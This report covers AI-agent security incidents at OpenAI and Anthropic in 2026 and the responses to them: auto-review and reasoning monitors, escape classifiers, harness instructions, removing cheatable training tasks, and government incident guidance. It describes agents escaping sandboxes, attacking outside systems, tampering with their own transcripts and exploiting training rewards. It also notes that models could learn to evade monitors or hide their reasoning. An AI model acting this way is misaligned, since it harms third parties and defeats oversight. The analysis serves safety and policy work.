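A program can check far more actions than a person can. In OpenAI's "auto-review", a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions before the harness executes it. If the call is risky, the second model blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to all workloads in which a model can use tools.

The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

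In August, Anthropic built a classifier that responds automatically when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. Anthropic has put a modified version into its higher-risk training environments.

In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

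These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. OpenAI measured them itself, on an attack it had already studied, after improving its monitoring to catch that kind of behaviour. It doesn't report how often auto-review flags harmless actions, and warnings help only if somebody acts on them.

The RSIGym case is more convincing in one respect, because the monitoring agent caught an incident nobody had planned. But it is a single case, and Anthropic's transcript reviewer would probably have missed one of the Mythos 5 incidents.

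The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught its incidents. That is a fair description of the monitoring at the time. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The new classifier is meant to close this gap, but Anthropic's August account doesn't give its detection rate.

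Reviewers also need records that agents can't alter. OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their own transcripts, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. According to National Law Review, the October practices also recommend checking findings with models from a different family. Wijk and colleagues had relied on one of the attacking models for much of their analysis.

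Review is riskier during training, because a model penalised for everything a monitor flags may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic changed its training classifier for this reason. It also tries not to score a model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide its thinking, but it found that it had accidentally scored the reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

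### Clear instructions and the figure of under 1 per cent

The largest improvement OpenAI reported came from the software around a model (the harness) and the model's standing instructions. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily models compromise systems outside their task. With the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of that measured with the short, generic instructions used in research tests.

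This result is also preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own test, which the company built around a known incident. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the Codex harness in another, and it doesn't give the baseline rate.

The figure is a relative reduction, so the remaining risk depends on the baseline. If agents had attacked outside systems in half of the original runs, they would still do so in up to 1 run in 200 with the better harness. That would mean up to 50 attacks in 10,000 runs, which is fewer runs than OpenAI launched in July. A successful agent could also share its method with others.

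In AISI's replays, an explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5, which supports the general finding. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no internet. A false claim about the environment may have led Anthropic's models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

Clear instructions have almost no drawbacks in everyday use. In a test of a model's maximum ability, however, they can hide what the model could do if someone removed them. They also can't replace barriers. Zack Korman, who heads the security company Embroidery, tells ITPro that relying only on a model's good behaviour is like guarding against dishonest employees by hiring only nice people.

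### Removing unsolvable tasks from training

Developers can check that each training task has a legitimate solution and that an agent can't earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic began these checks before its incidents came to light. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, tested the tasks and flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken set-ups or rewards for cheating. It restored the flagged tasks only after repairs.

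An experiment by Anthropic provides evidence that such flaws matter. The company deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the July incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outsiders' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

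The extra training was the main difference from the earlier version, so the comparison shows that flawed tasks can produce this behaviour. It can't establish how much removing them would prevent, particularly since Anthropic chose the 80 for being open to cheating, which isn't quite the same as being unsolvable. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's tests in July, three months after the clean-up began, although some of its training may predate the clean-up.

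It is also hard to tell an impossible task from one that no model has solved yet. If OpenAI had dropped all 198 unsolved tasks from its hacking test, it would have lost the ones best suited to measuring progress. A less drastic remedy is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. In training, this would work only if agents received a higher reward for honestly reporting failure than for succeeding by forbidden means.

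Unsolvable tasks are still useful for testing finished models. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not indicate such severe misbehaviour. It has since added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope, to see what a model does when it gets stuck.

### Official guidance

US work on this subject began in January with a request for information from NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the centre is now called CAISSI because an executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The guidance nonetheless applies to present-day agents.

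| Date in 2026 | Published by | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 May | Australian, US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies, including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Designing, deploying and operating agents securely | Recommendations |
| 16 October | CAISSI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Ten practices for incidents during training and testing | Voluntary |
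| 27 October | NIST | Ten principles for agents' identities and permissions | Basis for later guidance |
| 9 November | NIST | Attacks on agents and other AI systems, with defences | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

None of these documents is binding. The date of the first comes from CISA (2026), and NIST (2026) announced the draft.

The May guidance is the most cautious, recommending agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. This would rule out many of the uses that companies sell agents for. It also requires whoever deploys an agent to judge the risk correctly, and Cline's developers probably thought that using one to sort bug reports was harmless.

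The October practices address the July incidents more directly. Under these practices, developers should expect agents to find mistakes and vulnerabilities frequently, and should test their controls with both people and AI systems. After an incident, they should rebuild the affected systems and check that the new controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the incident. A replay alone might not have protected OpenAI in July, because its repair did block the old route. Letting a closely supervised agent search the rebuilt server for new routes would have been a better test.

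According to a National Law Review article, the October practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They could then affect contracts, insurance and lawsuits even though they are not law. The joint guidance came out earlier, in May, although the article calls the October practices the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents.

### Duties to report incidents

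Under the October practices, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' investigators. They should then give CAISSI and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses, but this too is voluntary.

NIST's practices cover victims but are unenforceable, and a developer can notify victims only after it notices the incident, which took Anthropic about three months in its earliest known case. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

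Companies' binding duties come from other laws, and the practices remind them to meet any that apply, including rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. California and the European Union have also passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. A report to an authority doesn't necessarily reach the public or the owner of a hijacked machine.
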